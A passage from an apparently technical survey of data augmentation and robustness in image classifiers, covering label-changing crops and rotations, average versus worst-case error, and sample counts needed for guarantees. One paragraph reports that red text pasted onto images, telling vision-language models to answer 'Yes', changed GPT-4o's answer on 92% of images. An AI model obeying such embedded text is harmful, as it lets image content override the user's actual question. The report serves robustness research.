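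Suppose alignment fails for an image $x$, and let $x_2$ be the nearest image with a different label, at distance $\varepsilon^*$. Some image $x_1$ then has the same label as $x$ but is farther from $x$ than $x_2$ is. If training enforces a constant prediction only up to some distance $\varepsilon\le\varepsilon^*$, it does not cover $x_1$, and the model may be too sensitive and misclassify it. If $\varepsilon>\varepsilon^*$, training enforces too much invariance, because the constant prediction extends to $x_2$, where it is wrong.

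Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as the classification task itself. With an aligned distance, one can classify perfectly by keeping one example of each class and giving every new image the class of its nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images of the same class and 1 otherwise.

A model with too much invariance still does well on the test set because benchmark data seldom include the altered digits and often contain cues that are more robust than the label itself. In a simplified version of the problem, one coordinate, $x_1=\pm\tfrac12$, determines the true label, and another, $x_2=\pm1$, nearly always has the same sign as $x_1$ in the cleaned-up data. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ withstands any change of up to 0.99 per coordinate, although a change of just over 0.5 to $x_1$ reverses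 the true label. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a similar cue for the digit 8.

Augmentation can help by making such cues unreliable. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to robust training, the models agreed with people more often, but they still did worse than an ordinary network against large pixel changes.

### Classes that lose while the average rises

Cropping is the transformation most likely to change the correct answer for a photograph. The standard method for ImageNet, *random resized crop*, cuts out a random part of the picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 with different minimum crop sizes and averaged 20 runs for each. As the minimum fell from 100% to 8% of the picture, average accuracy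 on untransformed images rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" dropped from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) found that random cropping hurt performance on about 12% of ImageNet classes, with no visible pattern in which ones.

Balestriero and colleagues' explanation is that when a crop no longer shows what the label names, a model that fits the training data perfectly has learned a wrong answer for that crop. The crop size at which this happens varies by class. When they tested six pre-trained networks on crops of different sizes, 8% of the picture was enough for some classes, while for others accuracy began to fall once the crop was down to about 50%. This test measures what networks can recognise, which may differ from what people can.

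Label changes cannot fully explain why cropping helps some classes and hurts others. Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters and does not alter the images, had the same mixed effect. For ResNet-50, a statistical test at 95% confidence showed no benefit from cropping for 4.5% of classes and none from weight decay for 30.3%. The effect of cropping also depends on the network. The share of classes with no benefit from it was 1.0% for a small vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network.

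Part of the accuracy loss comes from the test labels. ImageNet has one class called "sunglass" and another called "sunglasses", and cropping during training affects which of the two a model prefers. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) re-scored such models with annotations that accept every plausible label for a picture. For the 50 classes that strong cropping hurt most, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 5 percentage points to 1. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37. With the new annotations, "barn spider" did best under the strongest cropping.

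The remaining losses had a different cause. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but is still labeled "car" in training. The model then answers "car" for pictures of wheels, so crops from one class reduce accuracy on another. Among the most affected classes, 53% of the confusions were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 10% were between unrelated objects, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

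This also explains a failed remedy. Balestriero and colleagues had switched off cropping for the classes it hurt, and those classes did no better. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder cropping for the 50 classes that attracted the most additional wrong answers, "car" rather than "wheel". They compared the policies by accuracy on the original labels:

| Cropping policy | All 1,000 classes | 50 most affected classes |
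|---|---|---|
| Crops down to 8% for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% |
| Crops down to 60% for every class | 74.65% | 59.11% |
| No random crops for the affected classes | 76.11% | 43.02% |
| Milder crops for 50 classes that attract wrong answers | 76.68% | 56.34% |

The last policy gives the affected classes a little under half the gain they would get from mild cropping for every class, and it barely lowers the average.

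### More rotation, less resistance to pixel changes

Training on a wide range of transformations can make a network less robust to other changes, even when every label stays correct. An upside-down frog is still a frog, so rotating CIFAR-10 photographs by any angle preserves their labels. In *You can't have it all*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) trained networks on these photographs with random rotations of up to 30°, 60° and so on up to 180° in either direction. Wider training ranges made predictions more stable under random rotation but made the networks easier to fool with small pixel changes. When an attacker could alter each pixel by up to 2/255, less than 1% of the brightness scale, the network trained on all rotations kept its original prediction on fewer than half of the test images. A network trained on rotations of up to 60° withstood these changes better but was less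 stable under large rotations. Similarly, training against larger pixel changes reduced stability under rotation.

Kamath and colleagues observed that the average distance from an image to the decision boundary shrank as rotation invariance improved, which would explain why smaller pixel changes were enough to cross it. They also constructed an artificial data distribution on which the conflict is unavoidable. One coordinate agrees with the label with probability $p$, and many others each carry weak evidence that a small adversarial change can reverse. In the later version of the work, *Can we have it all?* (2021), they state that a classifier with accuracy of at least $1-\eta$ under random rotation has an accuracy under pixel attack of at most

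$$1-\frac{(1-p)(1-\eta)}{p}.$$

For $p=0.6$ and $\eta=0.1$, this is 40%. The proof relies on an older trade-off between ordinary accuracy and pixel robustness, so we can learn little from it about rotation in particular, and natural images need not resemble the construction. In practice, the conflict depended partly on how the networks were trained. Networks trained for one kind of robustness and then the other lost the first. Applying pixel attacks to randomly rotated images, and gradually making both the attacks and the rotations harder, balanced the two kinds of robustness better.

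### Can a well-chosen range avoid the problem?

The natural reply to the example of the 6 and the 9 is to exclude half turns when the task is to read digits. This reply holds for modest rotations. Tramèr and colleagues themselves assumed that rotations of up to 20° do not change which digit an image shows, and they discarded any example on which their labellers disagreed. Theory also favours augmentation when the label is invariant. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves that, for linear regression with enough data, augmentation then lowers the expected error due to noise from $\sigma^2 d/(n-d-1)$ to $\sigma^2 d_0/(n-d_0-1)$. Here $n$ is the number of examples, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance, $d$ the number of input dimensions and $d_0$ the number that remain once the model has to be invariant. With $n=100$, $d=50$ and $d_0=10$, the error falls from $1.02\,\sigma^2$ to $0.11\,\sigma^2$.

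Recent methods still leave the outer limits of the transformation range to human judgement. *ActiveAugment* (2026) selects during training from augmentations whose strengths its developers set beforehand by rules of thumb, and it assumes without checking that these augmentations preserve the label. *Ctrl-A* (2026) adjusts the strength of each operation during training, within a fixed maximum. In *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) describe the range by the greatest distance that any transformation can move an input. Their error bounds favour a moderate value, because a small one regularises too little and a large one distorts the data. However, two transformations can move an image equally far when only one of them changes what it shows, and this measure does not distinguish between them.

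Other work from 2026 sets the augmentation strength separately for each image. *Difficulty-Aware Sample Allocation for Adaptive Data Augmentation in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which covers models that label every pixel, combines the model's uncertainty, its loss, the rarity of the classes and the complexity of the outlines. All four describe how hard an image is, not whether its label would survive a transformation. *Learning-State-Aware Dynamic Generative Data Augmentation on Small-Scale Datasets* (2026) addresses label preservation more directly. It warns that using one strength for the whole image can distort the features that define its class, so it treats the relevant region separately from the background. Finding that region requires a segmentation model or a map of the areas that influenced a classifier, so another model must already have solved part of the task.

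Class-wise ranges cannot always be chosen independently. Suppose a developer allows both 6s and 9s to rotate by up to 90° in either direction. A 6 rotated by 90° can be the same image as a 9 rotated by 90° the other way, and no classifier can be right about both. If 6s may rotate by up to $\theta$ and 9s by up to $\varphi$, the two sets of images stay separate only when $\theta+\varphi<180^\circ$, so how far a 6 can safely rotate depends on how far the 9s may rotate.

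Class-wise ranges are also easier to use in training than afterwards. Each training image has a label, which the training program can use to look up the right range. A deployed system would need to have the correct label for a new image, such as 6 or 0, before it could check whether its answer is stable over the permitted rotations.

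## Average error and worst-case error over the same range

A classifier that makes few mistakes on randomly chosen transformations can have a high worst-case error over the same range, even when every transformation in that range preserves the correct label. Random augmentation trains the classifier on randomly sampled transformations, so it lowers the average error directly and the worst-case error only as a side effect.

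### How far apart the two errors can be

Take $N$ equally likely transformations. For an image $x$ with label $y$, let $s(x)$ be the share of them under which the classifier is wrong:

$$s(x)=\frac1N\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y(a(x))\neq y\big].$$

Average error is the mean of $s(x)$ over all images, and worst-case error is the share of images with $s(x)>0$. For an image that fails at all, $s(x)$ is at least $1/N$ and at most 1, so

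$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{avg}}\;\le\;\mathrm{Err}_{\text{worst}}\;\le\;N\cdot\mathrm{Err}_{\text{avg}}.$$

The two errors are equal if every image fails under all the transformations or under none. Worst-case error reaches $N$ times the average if each failing image fails under exactly one transformation.

Engstrom and colleagues test each image on a grid of $N=775$ transformations. To guarantee a worst-case error of at most 1%, the average error must be at most 1%/775, or about 0.0013%, which is one mistake in 77,500 transformed images. With an average error of 0.13%, a model could still fail on every image under at least one transformation. A continuous range has no finite $N$, so the average error gives no upper bound on the worst-case error.

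The factor $N$ also affects training. In the earlier example of models A and B, the one bad rotation had a weight of one tenth in the average loss. On this grid, a single bad point has a weight of 1/775. Reducing its loss from 2 to 0.05 lowers the average by 0.0025. Reducing the other 774 losses from 0.050 to 0.047 lowers it more, by 0.0030, even though the answers at those points were already right.

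This conflict between average and worst-case loss would disappear if training brought the average loss to zero, because the worst-case loss would then be zero too. But in practice, training stops well short of that. When a model gives a wrong answer, it assigns the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least 0.69. On the grid of 775, the average loss would therefore have to be below about 0.000009 to guarantee a worst-case error under 1%.

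### Rotations and shifts on three datasets

Engstrom and colleagues measured average and worst-case error on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. For both testing and random augmentation, they used rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10%, and filled the gaps at the edges with black.

The table gives the accuracies, and its last column divides average error by worst-case error. For images that fail somewhere in the range, this ratio estimates the average share of the range on which they fail. It is only an estimate because the random transformations came from the continuous range and the worst ones from the grid.

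| Dataset and training | Untransformed | Random transformation | Worst of 775 | Share of range on which a failing image fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% | 8% |
| MNIST, random augmentation | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% | 22% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% | 53% |
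| ImageNet, random augmentation | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% | 47% |

On CIFAR-10, random augmentation raised worst-case accuracy by 56 points, but the augmented network was still 32 points less accurate on the worst transformation than on a random one. It was slightly more accurate on randomly transformed images than on untransformed ones, so someone who compared only those two accuracies would conclude that rotations and shifts did the network no harm.

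On ImageNet, augmentation raised accuracy on random transformations by 5 points but worst-case accuracy by only 1.5, partly because it lowered accuracy on untransformed images by 10 points. Zhang and colleagues' identity splits worst-case error into clean error and boundary error. Clean error was 24.0% for the ordinary network and 34.0% for the augmented one, while boundary error was 44.5% and 33.1%. Augmentation made correct answers more stable, but the loss of clean accuracy cancelled most of the benefit. Against shifts alone, augmentation reduced worst-case accuracy from 60.4% to 45.7%.

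The size of the gain also depends on the set-up. A rotation or shift can push part of the object out of the frame, so Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view. The failures remained, with worst-case accuracy on ImageNet at 15.4% with ordinary training and 28.5% with random augmentation, a larger gain than in the main test. In the main test, worst-case accuracy was only 16.5% without the random crops that are standard in ImageNet training. Drawing the training transformations from a wider range, with rotations up to 40° and shifts up to 13% of the image, raised worst-case accuracy by another 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1 point on ImageNet.

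Testing rotations and shifts separately misses many failures. The augmented CIFAR-10 network had a worst-case accuracy of 79.0% for shifts and 76.3% for rotations, but only 58.9% for combinations of the two. Training against small adversarial pixel changes did not make networks robust to these combinations either. Worst-case accuracy after such training was 6.0% on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on MNIST, where the ordinary network had 26.0%.

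### Failures cluster by image

The augmented CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 41% of images under at least one transformation on the grid, while its average error is about 9%. Those images are therefore misclassified under roughly 22% of the transformations on average, or about 170 of the 775. They include the 10% of images that the network gets wrong without any transformation.

The network got all ten random transformations right on 79.9% of images. If failures fell on images at random, that figure would be $0.909^{10}$, or 39%, so the failures are concentrated on a minority of images.

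The failures are spread unevenly within that minority. If every failing image failed on exactly 22% of the range, ten draws would expose 92% of them, and accuracy in the ten-draw test would be about 62%. The measured accuracy was 79.9%, so some images must fail over a large part of the range and many others only at a few points. Engstrom and colleagues' counts per image agree with this. Most images had only a small number of failing transformations, but a significant fraction failed on 20% or more of the grid.

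### Searching for the worst transformation

The standard way to find a small pixel change that causes a failure is to start from a random change and repeatedly take a small step along the gradient, in the direction that raises the loss. Engstrom and colleagues applied the same method to the angle and the two shifts, with 200 steps per image. The table compares it with other ways of testing the networks trained with random augmentation, where a lower accuracy means the search was better at finding failures.

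| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random transformation | 99.4% | 90.9% | 68.6% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 98.8% | 85.9% | 66.1% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 98.3% | 79.9% | 50.6% |
| Full grid of 775 | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |

Ten random guesses found more failures than 200 gradient steps on all three datasets. On ImageNet, the gradient search did not reduce the network's accuracy below its level on untransformed images, but for two thirds of the images, the grid search found at least one transformation that made the network fail.

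Engstrom and colleagues explain this by plotting the loss of individual images against the angle and the shift. The plots contain many peaks, most of them low, and a gradient search climbs whichever one is nearest. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives little direction. The loss also has many peaks under small pixel changes, but in earlier experiments these had similar heights, so it mattered little which one the search reached. A search over angle and shift also has only three parameters to vary, which leaves it few ways around a low peak.

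Engstrom and colleagues marked the angles at which the network misclassified each of 50 ImageNet photographs, and found them scattered along the range, with correctly classified angles in between. The network may classify a photograph correctly at 10° and 20° but misclassify it at 14°, so testing only the ends of a range, or a few round numbers within it, can miss the failures.

Even the full grid can miss some transformations that cause errors, because its angles are 2° apart and its shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on CIFAR-10 and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet. A finer grid is practical for three parameters, but the number of combinations grows quickly with each added parameter. Ten values for each of six parameters would produce a million versions of every image.

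### What a few random tests can establish

A test with $k$ random transformations exposes an image that fails on a share $s$ of the range with probability

$$1-(1-s)^k.$$

With ten random draws, the chance of finding at least one failure is 92% for an image that fails on 22% of the grid and 1.3% for an image that fails at a single grid point. A few random tests can therefore find most of the images that fail often and still miss most of those that fail rarely. The next section covers how many draws would support a guarantee.

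Testing one random rotation per image measures average error, whatever the result is called. Taking the worst of $k$ random rotations, such as ten, gives a figure between the average and the worst case. That figure depends on $k$, so two such figures are comparable only if they use the same $k$ and the same range. The difference between two models can also depend on which error is measured. On MNIST, the ordinary network was more accurate than the network trained against pixel changes, by 6 points under a random transformation and by 25 points under the worst one.

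### The same gap in vision-language models

Recent studies of models that answer questions about pictures find a similar gap, though most of them count changed answers instead of wrong ones. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, used cyclic sideways shifts of 4 to 16 pixels. For GPT-4o, 8% of the shifted copies changed the answer, but 19% of the images had at least one copy that did. The figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash were 7% and 17%. Wani and colleagues found 6.2% and 16.8% for shifts with a small Qwen3-VL model.

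Totals over all types of change need more care. Rosenfeld and colleagues also pasted red text onto the images, such as an instruction to answer "Yes". The text alone changed GPT-4o's answer on 92% of images, so we can learn very little about shifts and rotations from the 93% they report for all changes together.

Their figures also allow an estimate of worst-case accuracy for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its answer stayed the same under all the visual changes for 71% of the questions. Of these stable answers, 88% were correct and the other 12% were wrong every time. The model was therefore right on every version of about 62% of the questions, compared with 79% accuracy on the original images.

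Average accuracy can also hide changes that partly cancel out. In Wani and colleagues' experiments, shifts turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones. Only the difference of 76 affects average accuracy.

Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, tracked individual questions as they enlarged the image, or placed it on a larger white canvas, in steps up to six times the original size. Some answers alternated between right and wrong as the size increased, much as the failing angles were scattered in the earlier experiments. Several models improved at 1.5 times the original size and then got worse. To separate these effects, Schild and de Melo measured how well a model keeps the answers it got right at the original size and what share of its initial mistakes it corrects at each other size. A benchmark that shows each image at one size records only whether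 the answer was right at that size.

Azmi, Hanif and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on a newer model, GPT-5.4. For *Sci-Rho*, they wrote 606 templates for science and mathematics problems with pictures, and generated ten versions of each by changing numbers, shapes, colours or functions. The correct answer can differ between versions, so this is not a test of invariance, but the inequality between average and worst-case error applies to any ten versions of a problem. On the English mathematics problems, GPT-5.4 answered 90.3% of all versions correctly and solved 72.4% of the templates in all ten versions. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have solved only 36% of the templates in all ten versions, so here too the mistakes are concentrated in some of the templates.

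Two models with nearly the same average accuracy can differ in the worst case. On the physics problems, two Qwen3.5 models had average accuracies of 86.7% and 87.0%, but the first solved 49.2% of the templates in all ten versions and the second solved 56.4%.

### Norms between the average and the maximum

Developers need not choose between the average and the maximum. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, connect the two with a single parameter $q\ge1$. For one image, with transformations drawn from a distribution $Q$, they compute

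$$\|L\|_q=\Big(\mathbb E_{a\sim Q}\big[L(a(x),y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

and then average over images. At $q=1$ this is the average loss. As $q$ grows, high losses count for more, and in the limit only the highest one matters.

Models A and B from the earlier example show the effect. A, with a loss of 0.1 on nine rotations and 2 on the tenth, has a slightly lower average than B, with 0.3 on all ten. At $q=2$, A's value is already 0.64, while B's is still 0.30. For $N$ equally likely transformations, the general relation is

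$$\|L\|_q\;\le\;\max_a L\;\le\;N^{1/q}\,\|L\|_q.$$

With $N=775$, the factor on the right is 775 for $q=1$ but only 1.9 for $q=10$. A low value at $q=10$ therefore constrains the worst case much more tightly than a low average does.

Estimating these values is harder than estimating an average. At high $q$, a few transformations with high loss determine the result, and random draws seldom hit them. Rice and colleagues instead draw samples from a series of distributions with density proportional to $L^t Q$. They raise $t$ gradually from 0, where sampling is purely random, to $q$, where it favours high losses. The method rests on the identity

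$$\log\|L\|_q=\frac1q\int_0^q \mathbb E_{a\sim p_t}\big[\log L(a(x),y)\big]\,dt,\qquad p_t\propto L^t\,Q,$$

which means that the geometric mean of the sampled losses estimates the norm. To draw the samples, a program proposes random changes to the current transformation and tends to accept those that raise the loss. This needs no gradient, so it also works for transformations such as flips.

Rice and colleagues tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with flips, crops, small changes of scale and rotations of up to 10°. For a network trained with random augmentation, the estimate rose from 0.19 at $q=1$ to 0.88 at $q=10$ and 1.71 at $q=1000$. The highest losses the search found averaged 2.02. Plain random sampling with the same number of samples gave only 1.30 at $q=1000$. An ordinary network had an average loss of 0.44 and a highest loss of 5.63, so augmentation more than halved both over this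 narrower range.

Which training method looks better can depend on $q$. For small pixel changes on CIFAR-10, a network trained on random changes had a lower value than an adversarially trained one at $q=10$ (0.55 against 0.73), but a higher value at $q=100$ (1.49 against 0.74). Training directly on the norm lowered the worst-case loss on MNIST, but it required so many samples that it was difficult to use on CIFAR-10.

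### Tolerating a small share of failures

Robey and colleagues' criterion, which tolerates mistakes on up to a share $\rho$ of the transformations of an image, is easier to interpret than a norm. If $s(x)$ now stands for the probability of an error under $Q$, then

$$\mathrm{Err}_\rho=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[s(x)>\rho\big]\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{Err}_{\text{avg}}}{\rho}.$$

The bound holds because every counted image contributes more than $\rho$ to the average. When $\rho$ is 1%, the factor is 100, regardless of how many transformations the range contains. On the grid of 775 transformations, this tolerance permits up to seven failures per image.

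A count of images above a threshold has no useful gradient, so Robey and colleagues train on the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of transformations, a quantity that finance calls *conditional value at risk*. It equals

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\Big\{\alpha+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb E_{a\sim Q}\big[\max(L(a(x),y)-\alpha,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

In each round, the program draws random transformations, adjusts the threshold $\alpha$ until about a share $\rho$ of the losses exceed it, and then updates the network to reduce those losses. The experiments used changes of up to 8/255 per pixel instead of rotations. DALE is the strongest adversarial training method in the comparison. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

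| Training | Unchanged images | Random changes | Right on at least 99% of changes | Adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Random changes | 94.2% | 91.2% | 79.2% | 1.1% |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.8% | 84.7% | 82.9% | 50.0% |
| Worst share of random changes | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Training on the worst share gave the best result for 99% of changes and reduced clean accuracy only slightly. But an adversary could fool the network on more than 99% of images, because it looks for the rare changes on which the criterion allows errors.

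Robey and colleagues' theory suggests why requiring robustness with such a tolerance adds so little error. They consider two classes whose data form round clouds in $d$ dimensions, and random changes of limited length. In high dimensions, nearly all such changes are almost perpendicular to the line between the two clouds and barely move a point towards the other class. The error added by requiring robustness shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ for any fixed $\rho>0$, but does not shrink for $\rho=0$. Rotations and shifts have only three parameters, so this argument does not directly apply to them.

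Later papers disagree about the best training method. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for this criterion, found that adversarial training usually outperformed methods designed for the criterion, both on the criterion itself and against an adversary. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that training with random changes improves the criterion but leaves worst-case robustness near zero, which is consistent with Robey and colleagues' results against an adversary.

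### When the average is the right target

Average error is the right measure when transformations occur by chance, each input arrives once, and every mistake is equally serious. If a photo service labels a million pictures, each with a random tilt, an average error of 9% means about 90,000 wrong labels, whether or not the errors are concentrated in certain kinds of pictures. The worst case can be meaningless. Rice and colleagues give the example of Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, so the worst possible noise can turn an image into anything.

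The average error depends on how likely each transformation is. If no transformation of any image is more than $c$ times as likely in actual use as it was in the test, the error in use is at most $c$ times the measured average. For the augmented CIFAR-10 network, $c=2$ gives a limit of about 18%. An adversary who can choose any one of $N$ transformations that were equally likely in the test corresponds to $c=N$, which gives the inequality at the beginning of this section.

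Augmentation can also raise the average error under a realistic distribution. In Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet results, the augmented network was 10 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one on untransformed photographs and 5.2 points more accurate on randomly rotated and shifted ones. On a mix of the two, the augmented network has the lower average error only if more than about 66% of the photographs are transformed.

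## How many transformed examples a guarantee needs

Augmented training covers finitely many versions of each image, but worst-case error depends on every version in the range. A flexible enough model can fit any finite set of versions and still be wrong right next to each of them. So a guarantee for every model that fits the augmented data must assume some limit on how the model behaves between those versions. The number of versions needed depends on that limit and on how many directions the input can vary in.

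### Linear classifiers

Linearity is a very strict limit of this kind. In *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) consider two classes of points in $d$ dimensions that a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional version of a straight line, can separate. Here "margin" means the smallest distance from an original training point to the hyperplane, not a difference between logits. Moving any training point by less than the margin, in any direction, leaves its classification correct. Rajput and colleagues ask how small the margin can be among all hyperplanes that separate the augmented data.

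With fewer than $d+1$ added points, the margin, which is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest original point, can be zero. A hyperplane has $d+1$ adjustable numbers, and each added point places one inequality on them. With so few inequalities, one can always shift or tilt the hyperplane until it touches an original point, without putting any point on the wrong side. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $d=3{,}072$, and even 3,072 added points do not guarantee a positive margin.

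One more point is enough for someone who already knows the best hyperplane, the one with the largest margin $\gamma^*$. In two dimensions, they can place two points labelled "cat" on the best line and one point labelled "dog" between them. Only the best line fits all three labels. This works in any number of dimensions, but the added points are not transformed copies of training examples.

Augmentation normally keeps each copy within some distance $r$ of its original. Under this limit, some data sets need a separate copy for each point of a class to guarantee a positive margin. In Rajput and colleagues' example, the points of one class lie on a parabola, spaced so that the tangent at each point is more than $r$ from every other point in the class. The other class lies far below. If one point has no copy, the tangent at that point separates all the augmented data, but with zero margin because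 it passes through the point.

### Random noise in 3,072 dimensions

Now suppose that a program makes $N$ copies in total, each by moving an original point a distance $r$ in a random direction. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the guaranteed margin is at most

$$r\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N+2\ln(1/\delta)}{d}}.$$

Most copies move sideways and hardly at all towards the other class, as in Robey and colleagues' argument about random changes. If we move the best hyperplane towards one class until it almost touches that class's nearest points, it still classifies all the copies correctly, because none has moved far enough towards the other class to cross it.

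For $d=3{,}072$ and a million copies, the limit is $0.11r$ at 99% confidence, or just under $0.1r$ without the confidence term. A trillion copies raise the 99% limit only to $0.14r$. Guaranteeing $0.5r$ would take about $10^{165}$ copies with the confidence term, or $10^{167}$ without it.

Rajput and colleagues' way out is to use longer noise. The guaranteed margin grows in proportion to $r$, so noise much longer than the margin one wants can achieve it with far fewer copies. With $M$ copies of *every* example, where $M$ is at least a constant multiple of $d$, the copies surround their original so well that no separating hyperplane can come closer to it than

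$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/d)}{d}}\;r.$$

This holds with high probability if the noise is short enough to keep the classes separable. A length of about $\gamma^*\sqrt{d/\ln M}$, times a constant below 1, meets that condition. With $M=d^2$, about 9.4 million copies per image, and noise about seven times as long as $\gamma^*$, the guaranteed margin is an eighth of the best possible one, provided that 3,072 dimensions are enough for the theorem's unspecified constant. For 50,000 images, that makes about 470 billion copies, far fewer than $10^{167}$.

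Noise that is too long can make the classes inseparable. For one point per class, Rajput and colleagues prove that this almost always happens with $16d$ copies and noise longer than about $15\sqrt d\,\gamma^*$, so choosing a suitable length requires a rough idea of $\gamma^*$. For linear classifiers, a standard optimisation method finds the hyperplane with the largest margin directly, without billions of copies. The linear case is therefore useful mainly as a test of what augmentation can do alone.

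### Nonlinear classifiers

For nonlinear classifiers, Rajput and colleagues replace linearity with a weaker condition. Whenever training points or transformed copies from one class fit inside a ball of radius $\epsilon$, the classifier must assign that class to every point between them. Linear classifiers that fit the data satisfy this for any $\epsilon$. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest training point satisfies it if $\epsilon$ is less than half the distance between the classes.

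Each original needs copies all around it. Enclosing a point takes a triangle in two dimensions and a figure with $d+1$ corners in $d$ dimensions. Some data sets therefore need about $d+1$ copies per example to guarantee any positive margin, and $d+1$ well-placed copies are always enough if none is farther than $\epsilon$ from its original. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, $d+1$ copies each comes to about 154 million.

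With random noise, the guaranteed margin is again a small fraction of $r$, of order $\sqrt{\ln(M/d)/d}$, and for some data sets no better guarantee is possible. Using longer noise does not solve this in general here, because once $r$ exceeds $\epsilon$, no number of copies guarantees a positive margin for some data sets.

It is uncertain whether trained networks satisfy the condition. Rajput and colleagues cite experiments in which networks often gave the same answer along straight lines between images of one class, but this is a tendency and does not give a value for $\epsilon$. It also helps little with rotations, because the point halfway between a photograph turned by 10° and the same photograph turned by 20° is a double exposure, not the photograph turned by 15°.

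### Three parameters instead of 3,072

Rajput and colleagues leave rotations and crops as an open problem, because these can move an image a long way in pixel space. But rotations and shifts together have only three parameters, so the transformed versions of one image form a three-dimensional surface within the 3,072-dimensional pixel space. The classifier has to be right only on that surface, so checking a fine enough grid of these transformations can certify the whole range, if the margin does not change too fast.

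Let $t$ stand for the $p$ parameters of a transformation, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let $m(t)$ be the margin in the usual sense, measured between logits. Suppose that for some known rate $L$,

$$|m(t)-m(t')|\;\le\;L\,\max_j|t_j-t'_j|\quad\text{for all }t,t'.$$

Divide the range of each parameter into $K$ equal parts and test the centre of every resulting cell, which takes $K^p$ tests. No transformation differs from the nearest tested one by more than $1/(2K)$ in any parameter. If the lowest margin on the grid is $\mu$, the margin anywhere in the range is at least

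$$\mu-\frac{L}{2K},$$

which is positive when $K>L/(2\mu)$. The classifier is then right on the whole range, including all the points that nobody tested.

For example, if $L=30$ and $\mu=1$, then $K=16$ is enough. For the same rate and margin, the size of the grid depends on the number of parameters as follows.

| Parameters | Example | Tests per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rotation | 16 |
| 3 | Rotation and two shifts | 4,096 |
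| 6 | The same with zoom, brightness and contrast | 16.8 million |
| 3,072 | Every colour value separately | about $10^{3{,}699}$ |

With one parameter per colour value, the grid is as hopeless as random noise was.

Random draws can replace the grid, but more of them are needed. If the classifier is right on $k$ random transformations of an image, the share of the range on which it fails is probably small but may not be zero. Ruling out a failing share of 1/775 with 95% confidence takes about 2,320 draws, three times as many as testing the full grid that Engstrom and colleagues used. For a continuous range, no number of correct answers can rule out all failures unless something is known about the margin between the draws.

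A known rate $L$ fills this gap. If the classifier fails at some point, the margin there is zero or less, so it must be below $\mu$ at every point within $\mu/L$ of the failure. Even if the failure is in a corner of the range, these points make up at least a share $(\mu/L)^p$ of it. When all $k$ draws have margins of at least $\mu$, one can therefore rule out any failure with confidence $1-\delta$ once

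$$k\;\ge\;\ln(1/\delta)\,\Big(\frac{L}{\mu}\Big)^p.$$

With the numbers above, three parameters and 95% confidence, this comes to about 81,000 draws, against 4,096 tests on the grid.

### Why the rate is unknown

The covering argument depends on $L$, and we rarely have a useful value of $L$ for a trained network. $L$ is itself a worst case, because it is the fastest rate at which the margin changes anywhere in the range. Measuring the slope at many sampled transformations gives only a lower bound on $L$, since the margin may change faster between them. Finding the point where the margin changes fastest is no easier than finding a transformation that makes the network fail.

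Multiplying the most that each layer can stretch a distance can in principle give a valid upper bound on the rate, but the bound is usually far too large to be useful. If each of 20 layers can at most double a distance, the product is about a million, although few or no inputs may be stretched that much by every layer. If the bound is a million times too high, the three-parameter grid would need $10^{18}$ times as many tests.

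Higher margins do not necessarily help either. The size of the required grid depends on the ratio of $L$ to $\mu$, and multiplying all logits by ten raises both by the same factor. Training on sampled copies rewards a high margin at the samples without limiting how far it drops between them. In Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet tests, correct and incorrect predictions alternated across the range of angles, so the margin for those photographs crossed zero several times.

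### Approximate invariance needs fewer transformations

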